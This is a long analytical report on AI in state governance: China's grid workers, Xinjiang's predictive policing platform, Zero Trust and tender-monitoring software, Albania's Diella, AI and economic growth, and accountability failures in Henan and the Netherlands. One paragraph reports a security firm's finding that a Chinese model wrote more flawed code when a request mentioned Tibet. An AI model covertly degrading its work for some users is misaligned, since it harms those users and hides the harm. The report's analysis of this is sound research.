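Chinese officials use the term "social governance" for the local management of disputes, services, policing and public order. Much of it depends on people rather than software. In 2004 Beijing's Dongcheng district divided its territory into small cells and assigned a worker to each. This system, called grid management, has since spread across the country. A typical urban cell covers a few hundred households. Its worker walks around it and uses a phone to report broken street lamps, fire hazards, quarrels between neighbours and people who may be planning to petition the authorities. A computer platform sends each report to the responsible department.

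Officials link this work to the "Fengqiao experience". Fengqiao is a town in Zhejiang province where, in 1963, the Party had residents supervise and "reform" people it had labelled class enemies, instead of handing them over to higher authorities. Mao Zedong told the rest of the country to learn from it. Xi Jinping has revived the phrase to mean settling disputes where they start. For example, a mediator might persuade a landlord and tenant to split the cost of repairs, which is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit.

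A rule against passing disputes upwards can also keep bad news from the central government, because a county will send up few complaints whether it has solved its residents' problems or silenced the residents. The government made the same mistake when it ranked provinces by how many of their residents came to the capital to petition improperly. Local officials responded by hiring men to intercept petitioners and lock them in unofficial "black jails", and the government stopped publishing the ranking in 2013. Beijing's hotline is better designed in this respect because it scores officials on how they handle complaints, not on how few they receive.

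Grid workers can help a frail pensioner and report a dissident on the same round, using the same list of residents. Residents usually cannot see or correct their entries. This may do most people little harm in ordinary times, but in Xinjiang, in western China, a great many people lost their freedom as a result.

### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

From about 2016 the police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system supplied by a state-owned military electronics company. It combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, electricity meters and officials' visits to homes, and flagged people for the police to investigate. Most of the people it targeted were Uyghurs and other Muslims.

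Human Rights Watch examined the phone app that officials used with the platform and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app asked officials to look into people for legal behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity, avoiding the front door, rarely speaking to their neighbours or enthusiastically collecting money for a mosque. The platform did harm on a large scale even though much of it seemed to run on simple rules rather than advanced AI. For example, it told the police to check anyone driving a car registered to someone else.

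According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to camps for "education and training" and arrested another 706 on criminal charges. Researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more at their height. China's government called the leaked documents fabricated and says the camps were vocational schools that helped to stop terrorism. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

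The platform shared its methods with more ordinary systems. Like Beijing's hotline, it gathered reports in one place, assigned tasks to local officials and checked whether they had done them. Like the grid, it relied on people going door to door. It differed in what the leadership wanted and in what residents could do about a mistake. Detainees in the camps had nobody to tell about a mistake, whereas Beijing residents can tell hotline staff who call to follow up that the lift is still broken.

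This also made it hard for the government to learn how often the platform was wrong. Nobody can know whether a person would have committed an attack, and people in camps had reason to say whatever would get them out. Officials who doubted the policy took a serious risk. According to leaked documents that The New York Times published in 2019, Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, released more than 7,000 detainees, partly because he feared that mass detention would damage the economy and his own career. The Party removed and prosecuted him. Local officials faced no comparable danger for detaining an innocent person, so they had a strong incentive to act on every alarm.

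### Watching officials with Zero Trust

Rulers can also use these tools to monitor their own officials. China's best-known attempt, which its researchers called Zero Trust, was a joint project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's internal discipline bodies. Chen's 2019 South China Morning Post article, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, describes how it compared government databases to find signs of misconduct, such as a sudden rise in an official's bank balance or a government contract won by a relative. The system could also check satellite images to see whether a road that a village had paid for had been built.

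Zero Trust helped catch 8,721 officials, although it ran in only 30 counties and cities. Some went to prison, but most received a warning or a minor penalty and kept their jobs. Most of the offences may have been small, or local discipline bodies may not have wanted to punish their colleagues. The figure also doesn't count false alarms, each of which a person had to check because the software gave poor explanations for its alerts.

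By 2019 several local governments, including Mayang county in Hunan province, had stopped using the system. Officials disliked having it search databases for information about their property and families. It also lacked a clear legal basis for searching so many databases, which gave its opponents a respectable objection. Whatever their motives, the officials it monitored could turn it off. A provincial newspaper investigating the same officials would have been harder to stop if a court had protected it, and it would have published its findings.

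China has since returned to the idea, with stronger support from the central government and a narrower target. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that the planning agency and seven other bodies issued guidelines in February 2026. The guidelines call for AI that flags irregular tender documents, supervises the committees that choose winners and passes clues about bid-rigging to the authorities. Yang's *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (2026) reports that the Party's central discipline commission also plans to make more use of AI and large databases.

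A system of this kind already works in Zhejiang. OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, describes alerts that led investigators to several cases of bribery and rigged bids. AI is better suited to examining tender documents than an official's whole life. If it flags three rival bids with the same spelling mistakes, or a company that always loses by a small margin, an investigator can check the suspicion against the file. A central government that pays for roads also has good reason to want honest bids.

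*AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) credits such tools with making China's campaign more efficient, but notes ethical concerns. China Leadership Monitor doubts that the campaign can solve the problem. It argues that Xi has increased both secrecy and the state's role in the economy, which creates more opportunities for bribes, and that press freedom, civil society and independent courts contain corruption better. AI that reads tenders does not replace these independent checks, because the discipline commission decides which alerts to pursue. Outsiders will not know if the software flags someone the leadership wants to protect.

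### Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella would do a similar job in a country where voters can remove the government and prosecutors can charge its ministers. So far it is mostly a plan. In August 2026 IntelliNews wrote that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. The government had promised that outsiders could audit Diella's decisions but had not fully explained how it would oversee a tender. In January the Kosovo newspaper Koha had reported that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations thought the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That seems doubtful, since Diella was not yet handling procurement.

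Rama still presents the software as a political improvement. On 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Hasanaliaj had already asked in *Albania’s AI Turn* (2026) who is in charge when algorithms shape the government's decisions.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that dealt with the AI minister. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. On 8 October, two weeks after Rama's speech, the court rejected their request by a majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’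 Diella* (2026) prints the decision.

The court said it had never before considered a case about AI. It stated that using AI cannot change the constitutional rules on who exercises public power and who answers for it, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace such powers. It then found that the challengers could not use any of three possible legal routes. The decrees affected only the prime minister and set no general rule. The members of parliament were not themselves a party to any dispute over powers. And the court could not review the appointment of a minister because, whatever the decrees called it, there was no actual officeholder.

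Legally, then, Diella is not a minister. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) also stresses that the decrees created no new ministry. The government won the case, but it cannot use the decision to blame the software for a bad contract, because people still hold all the powers involved. The decision leaves open what a company could do if Diella rejected its bid for reasons that nobody could explain. The company would presumably have to file an ordinary appeal against the tender, and prosecutors suspect that criminals have used a kidnapping to stop one entrepreneur from appealing.

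The investigation of the agency that built Diella has moved forward without help from AI. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) describes a December 2025 operation that led to restrictions on eight people. By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, cash and bank accounts. On 26 August police arrested a businessman who had been wanted for months and whom prosecutors accuse of being a central figure in the scheme (Tirana Times, 2026).

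The agency's former director was under house arrest until the High Court accepted her lawyers' appeal for a milder measure. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that in November 2026 she had to see the police twice a month and could not leave the country. No court has convicted her. Judges whom her accusers do not control reviewed the state's treatment of her, a protection that neither the officials whom Zero Trust flagged nor the detainees in Xinjiang could rely on.

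The case is also relevant to Gunitsky and Schneier's warning about the engineers rulers come to depend on. The agency under investigation runs most of Albania's government systems, and someone there could change how the software scores a bid more easily than any bidder could. Rama is right that software does not take bribes, but he leaves out the people who maintain it.

### Who watches the leaders

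The deployments differ less in their technology than in the people around it.

| | Who sees the data | Who acts on them | Who can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution monitors | Central government and the public | Environmental regulators | Anyone with another instrument can dispute a reading, but residents cannot remove officials |
| 12345 hotline | City leaders; callers know their own case | Sub-districts and city agencies | Callers rate the outcome; city leaders decide what follows |
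| City Brain | Traffic police, the city and its contractor | Traffic police | Drivers notice delays but have little say over the data |
| Xinjiang platform | Police and local officials | Police and local officials | In practice, nobody |
| Zero Trust | Party discipline bodies | The same bodies | Officials could resist or drop the system; the public could not see it |
| Diella, as planned | The government and its technology agency | Agencies that award contracts | Losing bidders, prosecutors and courts |

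Technology helped most where the leaders wanted the truth and had some way to check it. China's leaders wanted to know which cities had dirty air, and instruments could measure the pollution. They want honest bidding for road contracts, and investigators can check an alert against the documents. When they wanted to know who might become an extremist, no measurement could correct the software's predictions, and the software mostly gave officials more people to detain.

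A defender of these governments could say that this covers most of what citizens need. Dirty air, burst pipes and slow ambulances trouble more people every day than the ruling family's finances do. Local officials also commit many of the abuses people suffer, and a central government with better information can punish those officials. This is a fair point and the main reason to think AI can do a useful share of the work of independent checks without political reform.

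But leaders can stop wanting accurate information. In June 2023, China's official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 in cities reached a record 21.3%. The statistics bureau then suspended the figure for several months and brought it back with a new method that left out students. There was a case for revising the method, since a student looking for part-time work is not in the same position as an unemployed graduate. Still, the government had measured the problem accurately enough to get an unwelcome result, and nobody outside the government could make it keep publishing the figure.

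None of these systems examines the leaders. In October 2012 The New York Times used company records to report that relatives of China's prime minister, Wen Jiabao, had controlled assets worth at least $2.7 billion. Lawyers for the family disputed the report, and the government blocked the newspaper's websites. Software could now find such links between companies and relatives much faster, but in China it would run on databases that the leadership controls and send its alerts to a discipline commission that answers to the leadership. The UAE's AI agents will similarly report to the cabinet that deployed them. In Albania, prosecutors outside the prime minister's control charged his deputy with corruption before Diella had evaluated any tenders.

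## Does AI capability bring growth without political reform?

Part of the case for putting AI before political reform is economic, and it depends on three claims: a government can build AI without sharing power, AI will then make the economy grow faster, and the growth will last. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, yet its economic growth slowed over the following decades.

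### Building AI

China shows that a country can build very good AI without political reform. In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. China's main weakness is computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese level, according to a Stanford University figure cited in Kemelova's *Why Kazakhstan’s AI Challenge Might Not Be Adoption, but Capability* (2026). This leaves out government money, so it exaggerates the gap. China's shortage of advanced chips is due more to American export controls than to its political system.

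Political control can also make AI models less reliable, though the best measurement of this effect is narrow. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. About 19% of the programs had severe security flaws when the request mentioned nothing political. The share rose to about 27% when the request said that the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. A factory manager in Guangdong would probably never notice the effect, and newer models may behave differently.

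*AI-tocracy* found that Chinese facial-recognition companies released more commercial software after winning police contracts, but that does not show whether the money or the police footage helped them. Police work takes up engineers who could have been working on commercial software. The footage could still help, because a company can reuse what it develops from police video in commercial products, such as a system that tracks shoppers in a store.

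Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied facial-recognition companies that won their first police contracts between 2013 and 2019. They compared companies with contracts from prefectures that had many new cameras per resident to those with contracts from prefectures that had few. Both groups gained money, prestige and official contacts, so a difference between them is more likely to come from data. Over three years, the high-camera group released about 1.9 more commercial products than the other group, a gain of 20% relative to its output before the contract, and 2.9 more products for government. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, and the result held when the economists adjusted for contract value and local income or left out Beijing and Shanghai.

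The study counts products, not sales or profits, and the economists did not observe any data transfers. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, doubt that companies could freely reuse government data, because the contracts they read set strict limits. Yitu, which supplied facial recognition to railway police, had to return all data, delete its own copies and hand over the source code of custom software. Huawei, which runs cloud services for the Sichuan government, would owe 30% of the contract's value if it failed to return or destroy information as required. Cheng and Lim think that companies innovated because agencies paid them to meet demanding specifications, and that the companies trained their software on public, synthetic or privately owned data.

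A penalty clause does not prove that companies obeyed it, and Cheng and Lim accept that some may have had undisclosed access. Their explanation also does not easily account for the difference between the two groups, because police forces with few cameras paid for custom software too. Engineers could have learned from working with a large camera network without keeping any footage. Beraja and colleagues looked for signs of such learning and found some, but still attribute much of the gain to the data. The disagreement matters because an elected government with strong privacy laws could hardly copy the use of police video, but could easily pay companies to build difficult products.

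Cheng and Lim also find that the Chinese state commands AI companies less directly than outsiders often assume. They examined 15 companies that the government has named AI "national champions". State bodies own an average of 6.17% of these companies and have no stake in ten. The state also has influence through board seats and "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that can carry a veto over major decisions. Local governments attract companies with subsidies and relaxed enforcement. Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis commercially in 2022, before China had a national law on who is liable for a crash.

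The Chinese government can exert power over companies even when it owns only small stakes in them. The Ideas Letter recounts that in 2020 the authorities suspended the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and that its founder, Jack Ma, spent the next five years largely out of public view.

Most unreformed states cannot repeat what China has done. According to Kemelova, Kazakhstan ranks 10th in the world for online government services but 115th for collaboration between universities and industry and 112th for venture-capital deals relative to the size of its economy. It spends less than 1% of its output on research and development, nearly all of it public money. Kazakhstan's government uses software well, but the country has few companies that could build frontier models, so its growth will depend on how well it applies AI built by others.

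### From AI to productivity

Spending on AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive. Economists divide growth into three parts:

output growth = capital's share × growth in capital + labour's share × growth in labour + productivity growth.

When a government builds a data centre, the construction adds to GDP and the finished centre adds to the country's capital, even if the machines stand idle. AI raises productivity only if people and machines produce more with the same inputs.

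Some of the best evidence from China concerns online shopping. For *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), Lu Fang, Zhe Yuan and colleagues, one of whom worked for Alibaba, tested generative AI in seven parts of a large cross-border retail platform's business, using randomised experiments with millions of users. Sales rose by between 0% and 16.3%, depending on the use. Prices and other inputs stayed the same, so the retailer's productivity rose. But some shoppers would probably have bought similar goods elsewhere, so the economy gained less than the retailer did.

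The World Bank's finding that China's most productive firms gained the most from AI is also about individual firms. No one has shown convincingly that AI has raised China's national growth rate. A long property slump and a trade conflict with the United States affected the economy while AI was spreading, which makes any effect of AI hard to isolate.

The large figures cited for the Gulf and Kazakhstan are forecasts. In 2018 the consultancy PwC predicted that AI would contribute almost 14% of the UAE's GDP by 2030. To check that, economists would have to estimate how large the economy would have been without AI, while tourism, construction and immigration were also adding to growth. The UAE's plan to halve the time that government operations take is a target, and GDP would not fully reflect the time saved even if the government met it.

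The evidence from Kazakhstan consists mostly of supercomputers, training programmes and new laws. Kemelova cites a United Nations forecast that the global AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. That measures how much customers will spend on AI, which may be more or less than they gain from it. Kazakhstan's main AI programmes are very new, so the lack of results is not a sign that its political system is holding AI back.

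### Democracy and lasting growth

There is much more evidence on whether political reform itself helps growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It counted a country as a democracy only when several sources agreed, which gave 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. In the main estimate, a country that democratised had about 20% higher GDP per person 25 years later than it would otherwise have had, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

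The main difficulty is that countries tend to democratise during a slump and might have recovered anyway, so a simple comparison would be misleading. To address this, the economists modelled how each country's GDP depends on its own recent past. They also compared countries that democratised with dictatorships whose recent GDP had followed a similar path. Their third method used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves. If several neighbours democratise, a country becomes more likely to do so for reasons that have little to do with its own economic prospects. The three methods gave gains of roughly 20–25%.

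Democracies seemed to grow faster because they invested more, reformed their economies, provided more schooling and health care, and had less unrest, although the evidence for these channels is weaker than for democracy's overall effect on growth. The gain was larger in countries where more people had secondary schooling. It did not depend on how rich a country was at the start, which counts against the view that poor countries should wait to democratize.

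The study cannot show which part of political reform matters, because elections, limits on the executive and open participation usually improved together. A ruler who created independent courts but held no elections could not count on the same gain. A 20% gain is also small beside China's growth since 1978, which raised output per person more than twentyfold by official figures. Democracy might have helped China a little more, or disrupted the policies that worked, and an average across 175 countries cannot show which would have happened.

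Eberhardt (2021), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect of democracy differ by country and found an average gain of about 10%, or 7–12% under other definitions of democracy. He also found that dropping 3–7% of the observations makes the estimates based on regional waves of democratization statistically insignificant. The evidence that the effect is positive therefore looks stronger than the evidence for its size.

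*The Curse of Democracy* (2021) reports the opposite for this century. According to its median estimate, a rise of one standard deviation in a country's democracy score cut growth by 2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. After 19 years, this would leave a country almost a third poorer than it would otherwise have been. The estimate relies on long-standing differences between countries, and history can affect recent growth in ways other than through democracy. Oil exporters, for example, are often autocracies, and high oil prices helped them for much of the period. Acemoglu and colleagues avoided many of these problems by following the same country before and after it democratised.

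Partial reform may be worse than none. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) extended the 2019 method to 2024 and divided countries into democracies, autocracies and hybrids, which have features of both. GDP per person was about 20% lower in hybrids than in either of the others. Hybrids lasted almost 15 years on average, and the gap persisted in long-lived ones, so the disruption of changing systems cannot explain all of it. This may be because several groups compete to extract money, nobody is strong enough to stop them, and voters cannot remove them.

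The hybrid category is very broad, which weakens any argument a ruler might make from this result against starting reform at all. Campos and colleagues count a country as a democracy only if Freedom House rates it "Free", so the hybrid category would include both Albania and India, which Freedom House has recently rated "Partly Free". The two countries have little else in common politically, and the average is weak evidence of how a particular reform, such as Albania's independent prosecutor, affects growth.

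Steady growth may be a safer argument for democracy than fast growth. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that democracies have no intrinsic advantage in growth but that their growth is less volatile. Autocracies have produced some of the fastest growth on record and some of the worst collapses, and a government that takes China as its model cannot know in advance which it will get.

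### Growth figures from autocracies

Most of these studies use governments' own GDP figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares those figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which governments cannot easily fake. When an economy grows, people usually light more streets, shops and homes. If dictatorships and democracies were equally honest, a given increase in light should go with about the same reported growth in both.

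Martinez compared 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 and found that autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in night-time light. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 49% over 20 years would appear to have grown by 70%. The pattern held after he adjusted for many differences between economies that could affect how much light they use. It was stronger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so.

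If a democracy grows by 3% a year and an autocracy reports 5%, correcting for the average exaggeration of 35% lowers the autocracy's rate to about 3.7% and removes most of its lead. Exaggeration could account for some of the disadvantage that *The Curse of Democracy* finds. Exaggeration would also tend to make the 2019 study understate the benefit of democratising, because a country that starts to report honestly appears to slow down. The 35% figure is an average, so it may not be accurate for China or the UAE.

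In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that autocracies avoid inflating trade figures, which other countries can check, and inflate public investment and government consumption instead. Government AI programmes fall mainly into these two categories. If a ministry reports that its new AI platform has added billions to the economy, outsiders will find the claim much harder to verify than an export total.

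### The middle-income trap

Rapid growth often fades before a country becomes rich. In 2007 the economists Indermit Gill and Homi Kharas named this the middle-income trap. A poor country can grow by moving farmers into factories, copying foreign machines and paying low wages. As wages rise, it loses simple manufacturing to poorer countries, but it may not yet be able to compete with rich countries on new products. *China 2030* (2012), by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, found that only 13 of 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960 had become high-income by 2008.

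Both sides can cite the 13 economies that rose from middle to high income. South Korea, Taiwan, Spain and Portugal democratised along the way, whereas Singapore kept its governing party and Equatorial Guinea grew rich from oil under a dictatorship. Some economists doubt that the middle-income trap exists. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued in 2014 that very fast growth usually falls back towards the world average, whatever a country's income, so China's slowdown would need no special explanation.

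China's GDP per person is about one-sixth of America's, and The Ideas Letter places the country in the income range where growth has often stalled. Around 300 million Chinese people live on less than $8.30 a day. The government wants China to reach the income of a "moderately developed country" by 2035. But the working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade, and each new railway or apartment block adds less to the economy than earlier ones did.

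The growth formula shows why planners look to AI. Suppose capital grows by 5% a year and the workforce shrinks by 0.5%. If capital's share of income is 40% and labour's is 60%, together they add 1.7 percentage points to growth. For the economy to grow by 4.5%, productivity growth has to supply the other 2.8 points. The government could try to raise productivity by letting private firms compete with state companies or by giving rural children better schools. AI appeals to the leadership partly because it might raise productivity without threatening anyone powerful.

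The middle-income trap matters less to the UAE, which is already rich and wants income that will outlast oil. Kazakhstan has both problems, since it is a middle-income country that depends on raw materials.

### Growth without a skilled workforce

Low levels of schooling have been one of China's main obstacles to escaping the middle-income trap. In *Invisible China* (2020), Scott Rozelle and Natalie Hell point out that in 2015 only about 30% of China's workforce had attended upper-secondary school, a much lower share than in the economies that escaped. AI could make this less of a problem. A mechanic who left school at 15 might repair a complicated machine by following instructions from a model. But if companies need educated staff to use AI well, the shortage of educated workers will hold back growth more than before.

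The same uncertainty applies to the older evidence on democracy. If democracies grew faster partly because they educated more people, and AI comes to do much of what educated people do, that part of their advantage will shrink. An autocracy could buy skills as software without teaching its citizens to think for themselves. Data from 1960 to 2010 cannot rule this out, because no country in those years could replace large numbers of graduates with machines.

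Other benefits of political reform depend less on workers' skills. Eberhardt cites research suggesting that democracy encourages innovation by letting new companies displace old ones. A ruler who protects a friend's company from a better competitor slows growth, whether that competitor relies mostly on engineers or on AI agents. AI also doesn't protect investors from sudden policy reversals.

AI may make growth harder to check from outside, too. Researchers can see a new shopping district in satellite images, but not software that doubles an accountant's output. They could use electricity consumption instead, though a data centre uses power whether or not its work is valuable. Foreign sales would be better evidence, because a government cannot easily fake sales to customers in other countries.

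GDP per person may also become a poorer guide to how people live. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60 in wages. If AI raises output to 110 while wages fall to 50, GDP per person rises by 10% and workers' pay falls by 17%. By the measure used in studies of earlier decades, this would count as a success. Growth in those decades usually required more or better-paid workers, so most households eventually shared in it even where they could not vote.

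## What the ranking means for accountable AI governance

If the economy comes to depend less on people's work, those who cannot vote will need ways other than withholding it to challenge officials, including over how officials use AI. A government that puts AI ahead of political reform gives its officials new powers before anyone else gains the power to challenge them.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a ministry, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These include bad publicity and a ruined career as well as fines and prison. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish a ministry,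 but parliament can act on the ombudsman's report. Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

By this definition, a government doesn't become accountable for its software just by publishing a description of it, because nobody in particular has to examine the description and officials don't have to answer questions. Consultation isn't enough either, because people comment before a decision and accountability concerns what officials did after it.

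A state that can decide which AI systems run, inspect them and switch them off has control over AI, but it is accountable only if someone else can make it answer for how it uses them. China's regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, and the UAE's cabinet can direct the AI agents it is introducing across the federal government. Neither country has an independent institution that can stop its leaders from using AI against their critics. Accountability requires some control, because officials cannot explain a system they do not understand, but giving a regulator more power over companies does not make it more answerable to the public.

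### Red codes in Henan

In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used red health codes to stop a protest by customers of four rural banks, which had blocked withdrawals since April. The depositors were given no notice or reason, and they had no workable appeal. Several found out when they scanned their codes at Zhengzhou's main railway station (Chang and Luo, 2022, *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*). Of the 1,317 people affected, 871 were not in Henan, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. One woman told Sixth Tone that her code and those of four relatives turned red on 14 June and green again the same day, after heavy media coverage (*Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*).

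Global Times reported that the province's discipline commission had received many complaints and passed them to the health commission. Zhengzhou's own discipline commission opened an investigation on 17 June. On 22 June, the city commission announced that it had punished five people, according to The Star's *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022). Feng Xianbin, who ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, lost his Party and government posts. His deputy was demoted. The other three, including a manager at a city data company, received demerits for carrying out the order.

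The first red code that Sixth Tone describes appeared on 11 June, so the official correction took 11 days. Depositors and journalists forced the correction, and the authorities also had their own reason to act, because the zero-Covid policy depended on people trusting the codes. The investigators found that Feng and his deputy had acted on their own initiative. No body outside the Party could check whether anyone more senior had approved their actions.

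The investigators also did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer lists. A Shanghai lawyer, Chen Zhi, told Sixth Tone that the officials' punishment was an "intra-party punishment" and left legal liability unresolved. Two weeks later, some depositors' codes turned red again, just before about 400 depositors planned to gather in Zhengzhou. In Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), a depositor says her code turned green within minutes of a call to the city hotline. The city blamed a technical fault during a system upgrade, which may be true, but the depositors had no way to check.

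On 10 July a large crowd protested outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, and men in plain clothes beat some of the protesters. The next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying the smaller deposits. So the depositors got some of their money back by turning up in person, which the red codes had been meant to prevent.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch government has paid part of parents' childcare costs since 2005, and the tax authority runs the scheme. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had defrauded other benefit schemes, the authority introduced a model that scored applications by their risk of being wrong. The authority trained it on past correct and incorrect applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it received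 higher risk scores.

The model selected people for investigation, and human officials and a very harsh rule then caused most of the harm. If a signature was missing or a parent had not paid the full personal contribution, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Poorer parents owed the most because they had received the most. Managers also had a financial incentive. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes a plan that gave the authority €25 million for extra checks and required it to recover that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits.

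Officials decided that between 25,000 and 35,000 people had acted with malice or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. A later random check found that about 94% of these decisions were unjustified by current standards.

Dutch parents had more rights on paper than the Henan depositors, but for years these rights did them little good:

- **Notice and reasons.** The tax authority sometimes stopped payments without warning. When parents asked what was wrong with their paperwork, it often refused to tell them. The officials who reviewed the applications could not see why the model had given a high score.
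- **Appeal.** The authority handled objections slowly and without much independence. Parents could go to court, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, let the all-or-nothing rule stand in 2012 and did not reverse its position until October 2019.
- **Independent bodies.** In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. A month later the finance ministry told parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering. The minister responsible later called that answer idiotic.

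Members of parliament and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept asking questions. In June 2019 a minister accepted that the fraud case against the first group of families was too weak. By 24 December, 280 of the 287 parents in that group had received compensation, six years after victims first wrote to a minister and more than two years after the Ombudsman's report.

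In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry into the Dutch child benefits scandal blamed ministers, parliament and the courts for what it called an unprecedented injustice. The whole cabinet resigned the next month (DutchNews, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021). In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the March 2021 election and stayed in office, so the political consequences were limited.

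The remedy has been expensive and slow. In Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the minister responsible told the Dutch senate that the government had assessed all of the roughly 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. Each parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000. The average was €40,400, and the total was more than €1.7 billion (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About 9,000 parents were still waiting for a committee to assess further losses. The committee can handle only around 900 cases a year, so the government now offers these parents a quicker, standardised settlement and hopes to finish by the end of 2027. A later update in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette, reported another 286 claims for further losses in April and May 2026.

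Money cannot repair all of the harm. According to DutchNews' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025), the authorities took 2,000 to 3,000 children of affected parents from their homes. A special committee concluded that the scandal had played a crucial role in these removals. The committee interviewed 35 children and 61 parents who had volunteered, so its evidence is more useful for understanding how families broke apart than for estimating how many would have stayed together without the scandal.

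### Why the faster correction was the weaker one

| | Henan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Depositors found out when a code turned red | Some parents found out when payments stopped |
| Reasons | None at the time | The tax authority often refused to give them |
| Appeal | No workable route | Objections and courts, mostly ineffective until October 2019 |
| Independent body | None | Ombudsman, data protection authority, parliament |
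| Remedy | Green codes restored; five people punished | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim; all-or-nothing rule abolished; cabinet resigned |
| Time | 11 days to the punishments | Six years from the first letters to a minister to the first group's compensation; payments continue |
| Who forced it | Depositors and journalists | Parents, Ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament |

The misuse of the codes in Henan was corrected quickly, and Zhengzhou punished named individuals, whereas Dutch prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority. A defender of the Chinese system could reasonably cite this contrast, but Henan was the easier case because a few city officials had misused the codes in an obvious way and their superiors lost nothing by disowning them. In the Netherlands, ministers had asked for a hard line on fraud, the courts had approved the rule,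 and the mistakes were scattered across thousands of files.

Xinjiang is a better comparison for a policy that the leadership itself wanted. Officials there detained many thousands of people whom a police platform had flagged, and no Chinese court, newspaper or legislature forced a correction.

The Dutch case also suggests that courts and elections alone don't make a country safe. Parliament had passed the rigid law, and the highest court dropped the principle that penalties should be proportionate to mistakes. The parents benefited from having several bodies that could each reopen the question. Suppose four bodies each have a one-in-five chance of correcting a bad policy in a given year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The real chance was much lower, because the Dutch bodies relied on the same incomplete information from the tax authority.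 Parliament later ordered a wider investigation of anti-fraud policy, which the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* summarises.

### Rules that bind companies

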